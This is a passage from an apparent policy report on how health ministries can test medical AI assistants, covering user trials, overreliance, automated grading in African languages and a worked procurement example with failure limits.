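Multiplying the rates gives 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.32, so a product that is right 95% of the time helps at most about a third of patients. Raising its accuracy to 99% would help only 13 more patients per 1,000. Persuading users to follow 80% of the correct answers instead of 60% would help 106 more.

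Even 319 is too high, because some of these patients would have received the right care without the product. The calculation also leaves out the harm from wrong answers. Forty patients get a wrong answer to a good question, and if users follow wrong answers as often as correct ones, they will act on 24 of those wrong answers.

If users follow every product's advice about equally often, a question test will exaggerate the benefit but still identify the product that helps the most patients. It can identify the wrong one if some products are easier to use than others. For example, if a product is right 97% of the time but followed half the time, users act on correct advice in about 49% of cases. With a product that is right 92% of the time and followed 70% of the time, they do so in about 64%.

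A software seller can do little about the last step. *Medicine shortages undermining village health teams* (Jjumba, 2026) reports on a project that trained and equipped volunteer community health workers around Masaka in Uganda from 2021 to 2025. The share of volunteers with a bicycle rose from 7% to 74%, and more had training in first aid and disease prevention. But the share with the required medicines fell from 94.5% to 67%, and the share of sick children they treated fell from 60.5% to 22.4%. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes may have contributed. In the invented example, the same fall in medicine stocks would cut the number of patients helped from 431 per 1,000 to 306, and even a model that never made a mistake would raise it only to 322.

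### When members of the public ask

A trial led by the University of Oxford provides the clearest evidence that the first step can fail. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios, named the likely condition and chose what to do, such as calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual resources, such as a search engine.

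Given the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose a correct action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose a correct action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than people who didn't use the models.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information and that its answers sometimes misled them. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that small changes in a question could produce very different answers, and that users struggled to tell good advice from bad when a reply contained both. Some users misunderstood or ignored the advice, according to eNCA's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*.

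Testing the models without users already revealed part of the problem, though advocates of trials can cite this result as proof that benchmark scores mislead. Even when given all the facts, the models chose the wrong action in more than two in five cases. A test that scored only the diagnosis would have missed this. A ministry should score the action first, because a pregnant woman with a severe headache needs to know to go to hospital more than she needs to know the name of her condition.

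The trial used imaginary illnesses, British participants and models that are now old. Its comparison group could search the internet, an option many rural women lack. A product designed to ask for missing facts might also do better. Still, the researchers concluded that simulated conversations did not predict how people would fare. A ministry should therefore be wary of a seller's test in which software simulates the patient.

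### When health workers ask

Health workers should do better than the public, since they know which facts matter. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos. Each worker answered 15 questions that local women had asked about pregnancy, newborns, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. They answered every question twice, first with their usual resources and then with ChatGPT, which produced 1,080 answers. Four clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which ones had involved ChatGPT.

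Ratings rose on all six criteria, but not equally. Median scores for completeness and empathy rose from 3 to 4, while those for accuracy and safety stayed at 4, though the ratings with ChatGPT leaned more towards 5. The answers written with ChatGPT were also 60% longer, which may partly explain their higher ratings. The evidence is weakest on safety, the criterion that matters most to a ministry, because raters agreed least about it (0.44 to 0.50). They agreed most about which answers they preferred overall (0.72 to 0.77).

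The study came out in November 2026, but the workers took part in March 2024 and used ChatGPT-3.5, so the scores are weak evidence of how current products would perform. Everyone answered without help first, so some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. The lead author works for mDoc, which provides AI-supported health coaching, and the questions came from mDoc's coaching conversations.

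The workers' behaviour may be a better guide to current products than their scores. Most entered the question into ChatGPT word for word. The extension workers, who had the least clinical training, seemed to gain the most, but they were also the least likely to say they had disagreed with ChatGPT (a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for both doctors and nurses). Eight women then compared pairs of answers and trusted the version written with ChatGPT more in 60% of comparisons. The share was highest, at 70%, when an extension worker had written both answers, even though extension workers had questioned the model least.

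Pakistani doctors gained much more from AI in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial. All the doctors were first trained in AI, for 20 hours according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the study's leaders work. They then had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Experts graded their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

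GPT-4o on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, but LUMS reports that doctors beat the model in 31% of cases. Those cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seems to have missed, so telling doctors to copy its answers could make some decisions worse.

A similar American trial had a very different result. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Training may be one reason for the difference, but both groups of Pakistani doctors had it, so their trial cannot show how much it helped. The American doctors also scored much higher without the model, so they had less room to improve. A ministry that tested only the model would have seen a strong result in both countries and could not have told which doctors would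 benefit.

### When the advice is wrong

A second Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured overreliance, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. The researchers gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

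Doctors whose model suggestions contained no planted errors scored 84.9%, and doctors whose suggestions included some scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The second group saw errors in only half its cases, so if the other half were unaffected, scores fell by about 28 points in the cases with errors. Consulting the model was optional, but about 70% of the doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

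No real product should be wrong in half of all cases, so the 14-point difference overstates what a ministry would see on average. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation that suggests it is. Wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of the 223 health professionals in the simulation below its unaided level. The review also reports that juniors and non-specialists accept wrong advice more often, and that showing the reasons for a recommendation does not reliably prevent this. A ministry should therefore not assume that nurses will check an answer just because the product displays the guideline passage behind it.

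Overreliance can seriously harm care on one topic even when a product improves care overall. Suppose nurses handle 70% of cases correctly on their own, 90% when the product is right and 50% when it is wrong. If the product is wrong in 5% of cases, the nurses will handle 88% correctly, up from 70%. But if that 5% consists of every case with one particular danger sign, they will handle only 50% of those cases correctly, down from 70%. The ministry needs to know which questions a product gets wrong as well as how many.

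### Agreement with health workers

Some pilots compare an AI tool's judgements with those of the health workers it is meant to help. Whitehead (2026), in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, reports on a system for tracking illnesses that cause fever, tested in four districts. The system's judgements agreed closely with those of Village Health Teams, Uganda's volunteer community health workers. This agreement is useful because volunteers may ignore a tool that constantly contradicts them, but it does not show that the tool is correct.

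Suppose volunteers judge 80% of fevers correctly on a yes-or-no question, and a tool agrees with them 90% of the time. The tool could be right in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on who is right when they disagree. A perfect tool would agree with these volunteers only 80% of the time, and one that always agreed would repeat all their mistakes. Agreement can also be high because most cases are alike. If volunteers see nothing unusual in 90% of fevers, a tool that never flags anything unusual will agree with them 90% of the time. And if they see the tool's answer before giving their own, overreliance on it will raise agreement further.

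A ministry can check both the health worker and the AI tool against a third judgement that depends on neither. *Accuracy of recording of malaria rapid diagnostic test results* (Soebiyanto, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check at 16 public health facilities in Uganda. Staff photographed each malaria test as soon as a health worker had read it, and an outside panel read the photograph. A ministry could run an AI tool on the same photographs and count how often it would have corrected a worker's mistake and how often it would have introduced a new one. For fevers in general, the third judgement might come from a laboratory test or from a clinician who examines the child separately.

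### Average scores and consistency

A user sends a question once, in their own words, and gets one reply. An average score measures how often such replies are right, but not whether the same user would get the same advice if they asked again tomorrow or phrased the question differently.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 simple, non-medical questions to 18 models, six times each. The questions come in groups of four that differ in small details, such as names or the order of clauses. They measured consistency as the chance that four of a model's six replies to a question, picked at random, would all be correct.

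| Correct replies out of six | Average score | Chance that four replies are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |

Multiplying this chance across the four questions in a group gives the group's result. The five most consistent models averaged 96% to 98% correct on single replies, but only 80.5% to 92.4% on whole groups. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single replies and 29.4 points on groups. Two products with similar averages can therefore differ greatly in consistency. These figures do not carry over to health questions, because more than half the test questions involve pictures and the team kept only questions that some model had failed.

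About half of the shortfall on groups came from questions that a model got wrong every time. The rest came from questions it got right only sometimes, and a test that asks each question once will often miss those failures. When one of the 12 most consistent models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four questions, so a ministry that tests a single description of bleeding in pregnancy could easily miss the wording that the model gets wrong.

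How much a model reasons before it replies also affects consistency. Claude Sonnet 5.5's result on groups fell from 67.6% to 35.3% at its lower reasoning setting. A seller could lower this setting to save money without changing the model version, so the contract should fix the setting as well.

A ministry can measure how consistently a model answers by testing it on 30 danger signs. Nurses write each sign in four ways, perhaps in clinical terms, in everyday speech, in mixed languages and with spelling mistakes. A clerk sends each wording to the model six times, each time in a new conversation, which produces 720 replies. To keep the marking quick, a nurse checks only whether each reply sends the woman to care urgently enough, which takes six hours at half a minute per reply.

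The ministry should then report the share of correct replies and the number of danger signs for which all 24 replies were correct. If 14 of the 720 replies are wrong, 98% are correct, whether the errors concern one danger sign or 14. If they all concern one, the seller may be able to correct the fault with a better document or a fixed emergency reply. If they are spread over 14, the product is unpredictable, and no single correction will make it safe to use without a nurse checking its replies.

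### Adding a user test

A ministry can use a question test to reject a product that gives dangerous or inconsistent advice, since the Pakistani results suggest that even trained doctors will not reliably catch the mistakes. But the test cannot show that users will supply the right facts, follow good advice or reject bad advice.

A small randomised test with users would cover most of the steps between the product's answer and the patient. For a clinical assistant, a ministry could ask 40 nurses from ordinary clinics to see six imaginary patients each. Half the nurses would use the product, and the rest would use whatever they normally use, including free chatbots, since 10 of the 36 workers in Lagos had already used ChatGPT for medical purposes. A colleague would play each patient from a fact sheet, as in the test of conversations, but would reply to the nurse rather than to the product, so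 that the nurse had no ready-made question to copy. Graders would score the nurse's final decision, such as whether to refer the patient and which drug to give, and ignore how good the product's reply looked.

At least one of the six patients should have a condition that the product got wrong in the question test, so that the ministry can see whether nurses notice the error. The organisers should explain it to the nurses afterwards. The same format can work for products that use speech. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which doctors received suggestions from a voice-based tool while questioning the patient. The study also found signs of overreliance.

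Forty nurses with six patients each would make 240 decisions. A test of that size would usually detect a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 80%, even allowing for similarities between one nurse's decisions, but would often miss a rise to 70%. In Lagos, Munnee and colleagues paid each worker about $15 to $38 for travel. At that rate, travel for 40 nurses would cost no more than about $1,500. The test would also take the nurses away from their clinics for a day and require time from actors and graders.

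To test a chatbot that patients use themselves, the ministry could recruit women from clinic waiting rooms. A health worker would tell each woman a story or show it in pictures, and the woman would write to the chatbot about it in her own words. She would then say what she would do next and how soon. Women in a comparison group would get the same stories and decide without the chatbot.

Neither version reproduces a crowded clinic or a pharmacy that has run out of medicines. The ministry can check medicine stocks separately by looking up how many clinics had the ten medicines the product recommended most often in stock last month. If nurses with the product make no better decisions than the other nurses, the ministry has little reason to pay for a large trial, however well the product answered the questions. If they do make better decisions, the ministry can replace the invented rates with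 its own figures and estimate whether the effect on patients would be large enough for a trial to detect.

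## Can answers be graded affordably in local languages?

Every approach described so far relies on clinicians to grade answers, and their time is fairly expensive. The doctors who graded answers in Rwanda received US$9.17 per assessment.

Rutunda and colleagues used that fee to estimate the cost of checking every answer in a national service. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question per working day and graders accepted a tenth of the study's fee, checking would cost about $55,000 a day, or $13.2 million over 240 working days. This is consistent with their estimate of more than $13 million a year. At the full fee, the annual cost would be about $132 million.

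Ministries do not have to check every answer, however. A random sample of 300 answers a week measures a product's error rate about as well in a country with 60,000 questions a day as in one with 600. Grading that sample at the full fee costs about $143,000 a year. A purchase test would cost less, about $5,500 per product if two doctors each graded 300 answers.

Expert grading is therefore affordable for a single purchase test, if the ministry can find the doctors. It gets expensive if the ministry repeats the test in five languages after each of four updates a year (about $110,000), or uses experts to catch individual bad answers in daily use. Automated graders could help most with those two jobs.

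### How an automated grader works

Software sends a language model the question, the product's answer and the rubric, and the model returns the scores. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) gave each grading model the full Rwandan rubric and four examples of doctors' scores, and told it not to let length or wording affect the result. Each model returned a score and a brief justification for every criterion.

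The next step is to compare these scores with experts' scores for the same answers. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which they agree, but this can be high just because most cases are alike, as with the Ugandan fever tool. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which open models agreed with people on 68% to 99% of safety judgements. A buyer can learn little from those figures without knowing how many of the answers were unsafe.

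Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Williams and colleagues used a version that squares each difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two graders ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the graders' average squared difference is 0.8, and matching their scores at random would give 1.0, kappa is 0.2.

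Kappa does not show which grader gives higher scores, so the study also compared expected scores. It treated an automated grader as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion only if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

### Five graders compared with Rwandan doctors

Williams and colleagues tested five models as graders on about 3,000 answers from the earlier Rwandan study, most of them in English and the rest in Kinyarwanda. Six general practitioners with three to five years' experience had already scored these answers.

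The automated graders agreed with one another more than the doctors did. Average kappa was 0.90 when the same model graded the answers again, 0.53 between different models, and 0.32 between doctors. It was only 0.22 between models and doctors, so the models seem to share grading tendencies that the doctors do not. Asking a second model to confirm the first model's score is therefore a weaker check than it appears.

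| Grader | Overall, compared with doctors | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Odds ratio for a higher score as length increases | Change in gap from doctors in Kinyarwanda, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Close, but not proven equivalent | 4 | 2.57 | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | More lenient | 3 | 1.11 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | Much harsher | 2 | 1.20 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Much more lenient | 1 | 3.38 | +0.10 |
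| GPT-OSS | More lenient | 0 | 1.98 | −0.13 |

The paper's discussion lists one matched criterion for GPT-5 instead of two. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested, so the kinds of error are more useful to a ministry than the ranking.

Gemini's odds of giving a higher score were 5.8 times the doctors', while GPT-5's were a third of the doctors'. A ministry can correct a consistent error like this if it has some human scores for comparison. Bias towards long answers is harder to correct because it affects some products more than others. The doctors had a slight bias of this kind (1.20), but Claude's was much stronger, even though it came closest to the doctors overall and was told to ignore length. If one bidder's product writes longer answers than another's, Claude could score it higher just for length.

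Gemini and GPT-5 also favoured answers from their own model families, with odds ratios of 1.66 and 1.23, so it would be sensible to choose a grader from a company that did not make any bidder's model. The doctors' preference for answers by other clinicians was apparently stronger (2.65). That is hard to reconcile with the higher average scores they gave the models, so these odds ratios should be read with some caution.

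All five graders failed on demographic bias, giving nearly every answer a perfect score although the doctors had marked some down. All except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content. The graders were better at noticing missing information, so an automated grader may well pass an answer that includes everything a nurse needs but surrounds it with irrelevant text.

Combining the graders helped only a little. A weighted average of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma matched the doctors on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen the weights to fit the same doctors' scores, so it might do worse on new answers. A simple average of all five graders matched the doctors on one criterion.

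The language results are mixed, and the English and Kinyarwanda tests used different questions. MedGemma's result is the most worrying because it graded more leniently in Kinyarwanda, which could hide dangerous answers. A ministry could also run MedGemma on its own computers, so might otherwise prefer it for confidential messages.

Claude was the most expensive grader, at $0.122 for each Kinyarwanda answer. A doctor would cost 75 times as much at the full fee, but only about 7.5 times as much at the reduced fee in the national estimate. Grading 60,000 answers every working day with Claude would still cost about $1.8 million a year. Writing a Kinyarwanda answer cost an average of $0.0044 in the earlier study, so grading an answer with Claude could cost nearly 28 times as much as writing it. A ministry would need to use a cheaper grader or grade only a sample of answers.

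### Why other studies are more optimistic

OpenAI's HealthBench team reported that GPT-4.1 matched doctors as a grader on all 34 criteria it assessed. Williams and colleagues suggest that the type of rubric may explain much of the difference. HealthBench graders answer yes-or-no questions about each case, while graders using the Rwandan rubric rate broad qualities such as the severity of possible harm. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* also cites a study in which rubrics written for each question worked better than general ones.

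The Rwandan graders were at a further disadvantage because their instructions included no national guidelines. Williams and colleagues think that adding guidelines and information about local disease patterns might narrow the gap, but they didn't test this. A ministry could try it cheaply by giving the grader the relevant guideline passage with each question.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that automated graders agreed moderately to strongly with experts in many settings, but that agreement differed greatly between tasks, rubrics and models. It recommends using automated graders to complement experts rather than replace them.

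There is much less evidence from low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found only 8 of 33 studies in which at least half the languages tested were low-resource, and six of those eight focused mainly on South Asian languages. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's scores for language lessons in ten African languages with those of native speakers. GPT-5.2 usually gave lower scores, and it disagreed with the speakers more in Yoruba and Zulu than in some other languages. The lessons were not about health, but the result is a good reason to check a grader separately in each language.

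### How much models still differ by language

A ministry with several national languages could sometimes test in one and get nearly the right results for the rest, but only for a few large models. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages on a benchmark called GlobMed-Bench. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in one run of 125 multiple-choice questions.

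| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 90.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 87.2 | 87.2 | 81.6 | 73.6 | 54.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 90.4 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 57.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 82.4 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 47.2 | 10.4 |
| MedGemma-4B | 67.2 | 42.4 | 31.2 | 18.4 | 17.6 |

Gemini got only two more questions right in Swahili than in English, which could easily be chance. The losses in Wolof and among the small models are far too large to be chance. Today's leading models probably do better than these, but an offline product may still run on a model as small as the last one.

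A higher score in a local language than in English can also indicate a problem. In another part of the benchmark, models had to decide whether a statement followed from a text or contradicted it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 70.9% of the time in Yoruba and 50.2% in English. On the multiple-choice questions, it scored 43.2% in Yoruba and 78.4% in English, so it is unlikely to understand Yoruba better. More plausibly, it kept choosing the same answer in Yoruba, and that answer was usually correct.

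Yang and colleagues also translated 30 HealthBench conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.68 in Swahili and 0.54 in Yoruba but only 0.44 in English, and DeepSeek R1 also did better in both African languages than in English. GPT-5.5 graded the English answers, while two medical experts graded each answer in the other languages, so the African-language scores may be higher because the experts graded more generously. A ministry would make the same mistake if it compared English scores given by software with Hausa scores given by nurses.

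*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sorts languages by how ready they are for inclusion in AI safety tests, based on the amount of text online, translation quality, the number of speakers and national AI policy.

| Readiness | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Kinyarwanda |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Bemba, Twi, Xhosa, Tswana |
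| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Luo, Kikuyu, Ganda |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

"Fully ready" means that researchers have enough material to test a model in the language, not that models are safe in it. The small models in the Nigerian study, for example, gave poor answers in Hausa. For a ministry, the list is mainly a guide to how much test material and translation help it is likely to find.

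The report also found a larger language gap in smaller models, though all the models it tested are now old. Across seven general tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 81% in English and 67% in 14 African languages. Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, averaged 70% and 40%.

### What a translated test can hide

Translating an English question set looks like the cheapest way to test a new language, but translation errors can distort the results. For GlobMed, Yang and colleagues used one model to draft each translation, a second step to suggest corrections and a third to revise the text. Experts then rated 300 translations in each of six languages. Average accuracy was 4.93 out of 5 in French, 4.41 in Swahili and 3.74 in Yoruba. The two Yoruba experts agreed on the broad category of a translation's accuracy only 53% of the time. The medical dictionary that supported the translators covered eight languages, none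 of them African. Some of the models' wrong answers in Yoruba may therefore be due to translation errors in the questions.

A grammatically correct translation can cause the opposite problem, by making a product look better than it is. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build software that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency. The first version used phrases translated from English. A Kinyarwanda speaker found them grammatical but unlike anything a patient would say. They followed English sentence structure, sounded clinical and left out the borrowed words people use, such as "malaria", "pressure" and "sugar". No clinician has reviewed the project, but any fluent speaker can judge this fault.

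A product might handle test sentences translated from English well and still fail with real patients. A translated test would probably never include the Kenyan message "my baby is not playing", because the translator would start from "my baby has stopped moving".

Bayizere's project also shows that a large test set can contain little variety. Its test set had 17,942 items, but software had generated them all from nine sentences by changing the openings and endings. A ministry should ask a seller how many questions people wrote separately.

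Writing questions in the local language and translating them into English for the record is usually better than the reverse. GPT-4o's translations into English needed few corrections in Rwanda, whereas Azime and colleagues found that translation into African languages was notably harder for models than other tasks. Graders should also read the product's original reply, because translation software can hide a mistake by turning a confused sentence into a clear one.

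If a ministry has to translate questions from English, back-translation will catch some errors. One person translates a question into Hausa, and another translates it back without seeing the original. If "for two days" comes back as "twice a day", the Hausa version needs checking. But a stiff, word-for-word translation may translate back perfectly, so back-translation can't show whether a patient would speak that way. At least two native speakers, one of them a nurse, should therefore read the questions aloud and rewrite any that sound wrong.

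### Tokens and speech

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge by the token. In the Rwandan study, answers averaged 1,173 tokens in Kinyarwanda and 905 in English, although the word counts were similar. Each answer cost $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda and $0.0035 in English, a difference of only about $54 a day for 60,000 daily questions. Token limits may matter more, because a limit that leaves room for a full answer in English could cut off a Kinyarwanda answer before the advice to go to hospital. The ministry should test each language with the token limits the product will use.

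Speech-recognition errors deserve more of the ministry's attention. The Rwandan scores exclude them because linguists had corrected the transcripts. A ministry can measure their effect by testing a voice product on 100 recordings and then on corrected transcripts of the same recordings. If the product gives dangerous advice seven times with the recordings and twice with the transcripts, speech recognition probably accounts for most of the difference.

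The usual measure of speech recognition, word error rate, divides the number of wrong, missing and extra words by the number of words spoken. It gives a misheard greeting the same weight as "fifteen" misheard as "fifty". The ministry should separately count errors in numbers, drug names, danger signs and words such as "not". In text, a single typing error led Bayizere's urgency classifier to change its rating for 21% of messages. The classifier was not a foundation model, but the same check is easy to run on any product.

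### Dividing the grading between doctors and software

Clinicians should judge whether each answer in the purchase test is dangerous. This costs about $5,500 per product and language, which is small compared with the harm a missed fault could do. Software can do more of the repeat testing and monitoring.

| What to check | Who should grade it |
|---|---|
| Reply is in the right language, within the length limit and complete | Ordinary software, with a speaker checking mixed-language replies |
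| Yes-or-no points written for the question, such as "tells her to go to hospital today" | Automated grader, once validated in that language |
| Missing information | Automated grader as a first screen, then a clinician |
| Possible harm and agreement with the national guideline | Clinician |
| Irrelevant content and demographic bias | Clinician |
| Local expressions and what local clinics can provide | Clinician who speaks the language |

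How many answers people must check depends on what the ministry needs from the automated grader. For average scores, about 100 answers per product and language may be enough. Suppose the grader gives a product 4.4 on average, but scores 0.3 points higher than the doctors on the 100 answers both graded. The corrected average is then 4.1. If the differences between grader and doctors typically vary by about one point, 100 answers make this correction accurate to within about 0.2 points. Each product needs its own correction because graders differ in how much they reward long answers.

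A sample must contain enough dangerous answers to show how often a grader misses them. A grader that catches all 30 dangerous answers in a sample could still be missing up to about 10% of such answers overall. With 60, the limit is about 5%. If three in 100 answers are dangerous, doctors would have to grade 2,000 to find 60. They could reach 60 sooner by altering good answers, for example by changing a dose or deleting a referral. The set should also include real failures from the purchase test, because altered answers may be easier to spot.

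Suppose a service then gives 10,000 answers a month, of which 100 are dangerous, and the grader flags 80 of those and 5% of the safe ones. Doctors would read the 575 flagged answers and a random 300 of the rest. Including the grader, this costs about $9,200 a month, compared with $91,700 for having one doctor assess every answer.

Twenty dangerous answers would still get through, and slightly more than half the time the random sample of 300 would contain none of them. A sample with no dangerous answers is therefore poor evidence that the grader is working. The ministry should also run the set of known dangerous answers through the grader every month, and whenever the grader's model changes. If the grader starts to miss several of them, doctors should go back to reading a larger random sample until someone fixes the grader.

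Williams and colleagues point out that a model that disagrees with doctors may sometimes be closer to the truth. When a doctor and the grader disagree about a possible danger, a specialist should decide the case using the national guideline.

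## A worked example, from test plan to contract

Suppose a health ministry has to choose between two AI assistants that answer pregnant women's questions over WhatsApp. The ministry, the products and their results are imaginary, and any figure without a named source or an earlier mention is an assumption. A local company sells Product A for $1 per woman a year, and a foreign company offers Product B free for the first year. A programme manager, a midwife and a data clerk work on the purchase for the ministry.

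### The need and the present service

The ministry runs a helpline on which six nurses answer about 400 messages a day. A woman who writes at night waits until morning, and at busy times she waits five hours. The ministry therefore needs faster replies, especially at night. The team first prices the obvious alternative, a night shift of four more nurses at $24,000 a year. That would be enough for the present service but not for the 15,000 questions a day the minister hopes to reach, so the team goes ahead with the test.

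The ministry then measures how safe the current service is. Two doctors from outside the ministry read 500 of the nurses' old replies and mark as unsafe any that could lead to serious harm if the woman followed the advice. They find 20, or 4%. Without this figure, the ministry could not tell whether a product that gives unsafe advice in 2% of replies would make things better or worse.

### Failure criteria

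Before the ministry tests either product, its senior official signs a one-page list of limits and files a copy with the procurement authority. The official signs first because someone who has already seen the scores can nearly always find a reason to change a limit.

| Test | The product fails if |
|---|---|
| 300 messages that describe danger signs | More than 3 replies do not send the woman to urgent care |
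| 500 ordinary questions | More than 11 answers are unsafe |
| User test | Women with the product do not choose urgent care more often than women without it, by a margin too large for chance |
| Access | The seller refuses a test connection to the full product, or the right to publish the result |

The limit of 11 comes from the nurses' rate of 4%. Ten unsafe answers in 500 is 2%, but another 500 questions would probably have given a slightly different count, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. The ministry wants to be fairly sure that a product is no less safe than its nurses, so it requires the upper end of the interval to stay below 4%. Eleven unsafe answers put the upper end at 3.9%, and twelve put it at 4.2%. The nurses' own rate is uncertain too (2.6% to 6.1%), so using 4% as the threshold is a policy choice that the ministry should be ready to defend.

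The list also allows a seller that fails to repair its product and try once more, on unused questions and at its own expense.

### Collecting 500 private questions

The team needs 1,000 usable questions, 500 for this test and 500 for retests. Cleaning removed about a third of the nurses' cases in Kenya, so the team collects 1,500. Half are old helpline messages with names removed. The other half come from nurses, who write down questions women have asked them, in the women's own words.

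PATH planned for 40 questions per nurse in Kenya. At that rate 19 nurses would be enough, and the ministry invites 24 in case some do not come. PATH also warns that cases recalled in a workshop are subject to memory bias, so the nurses keep a notebook for two weeks beforehand. Each nurse signs a consent form and an intellectual property form. The second form is needed because the ministry cannot keep questions private if it is unclear who owns them.

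The midwife removes duplicates and notes beside each question which page of the national guideline contains the answer. The clerk then draws 500 questions at random and locks the rest away.

### Danger signs and rare harms

About 7% of messages to Kenya's PROMPTS service are urgent. If the same is true here, the 500 questions will include only about 35 urgent ones. A product that misses one emergency in twenty would still have about a one-in-six chance of getting all 35 right, so the test needs a separate, larger sample of messages about danger signs. Midwives write 300 messages for this sample, ten about each of 30 danger signs.

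With a limit of three misses, a product that misses 3% of emergencies has only about a 2% chance of passing, while one that misses 0.5% has about a 93% chance. A product that misses 1% will pass about two times in three, so the limit does not separate borderline products well. These figures assume that the misses are unrelated, which may not be true, so the team also lists the misses by danger sign.

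Product B's seller sends a brochure reporting no unsafe answers in a test of 300. As with audits of a live service, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 150 unsafe answers a day at 15,000 questions. A product with that rate would get the same clean result in about 5% of tests (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). When a test finds no unsafe answers, the highest plausible rate is roughly three divided by the number of answers tested.

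| Answers tested, none unsafe | True rate could still be about | Unsafe answers a day at 15,000 questions | Cost of two doctors' grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 450 | $1,834 |
| 300 | 1% | 150 | $5,502 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 90 | $9,170 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 | $55,020 |

To rule out a harm that affects one answer in 10,000, the doctors would have to grade about 30,000 answers without finding a case of it, which would cost about $550,000. A small ministry won't pay that before a purchase, so it has to look for the rarest harms after launch, and the contract has to give it the means to do so.

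### Blind grading

The clerk sends the same 500 questions to both products in the same week and records each product's version and settings. The clerk then removes product names and standard greetings, gives each answer a code and shuffles the answers. Two doctors grade every answer separately. If only one marks an answer unsafe, a third, more senior doctor decides.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
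| Average rating out of 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unsafe answers in 500 | 10 | 20 |
| Danger signs missed in 300 | 2 | 3 |

Product B has the higher average but twice as many unsafe answers, 20 against 10. Both products answered the same 500 questions, so the team can compare them one question at a time. If each had answered a different set of 500, the gap would be weak evidence. Two equally safe products would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time, just because one got harder questions.

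| | B's answer safe | B's answer unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A's answer safe** | 478 | 12 |
| **A's answer unsafe** | 2 | 8 |

The 486 questions on which both products were safe or both were unsafe do not help the ministry choose between them. On the other 14, product B was the unsafe one 12 times. If the products were equally safe, each of those 14 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split of 12 to 2 or wider would happen only 1.3% of the time. Asking both products the same questions gives the ministry this stronger evidence at no extra cost.

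Product B fails because it gave 20 unsafe answers in 500, and the limit is 11. Its seller objects that this 4% rate is the same as the nurses' and that the product replies in seconds at any hour, so women would be better off with it. The seller has a point, because equally safe advice that arrives ten hours sooner could well save lives. But with a sample of 500, the true rate could be as high as 6.1%, and the ministry has another product that also replies at night. If product B had been the only bidder, the ministry might have had reason to set a looser limit, but it should have done so before the test. The seller may still use its one retest.

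### User test and decision

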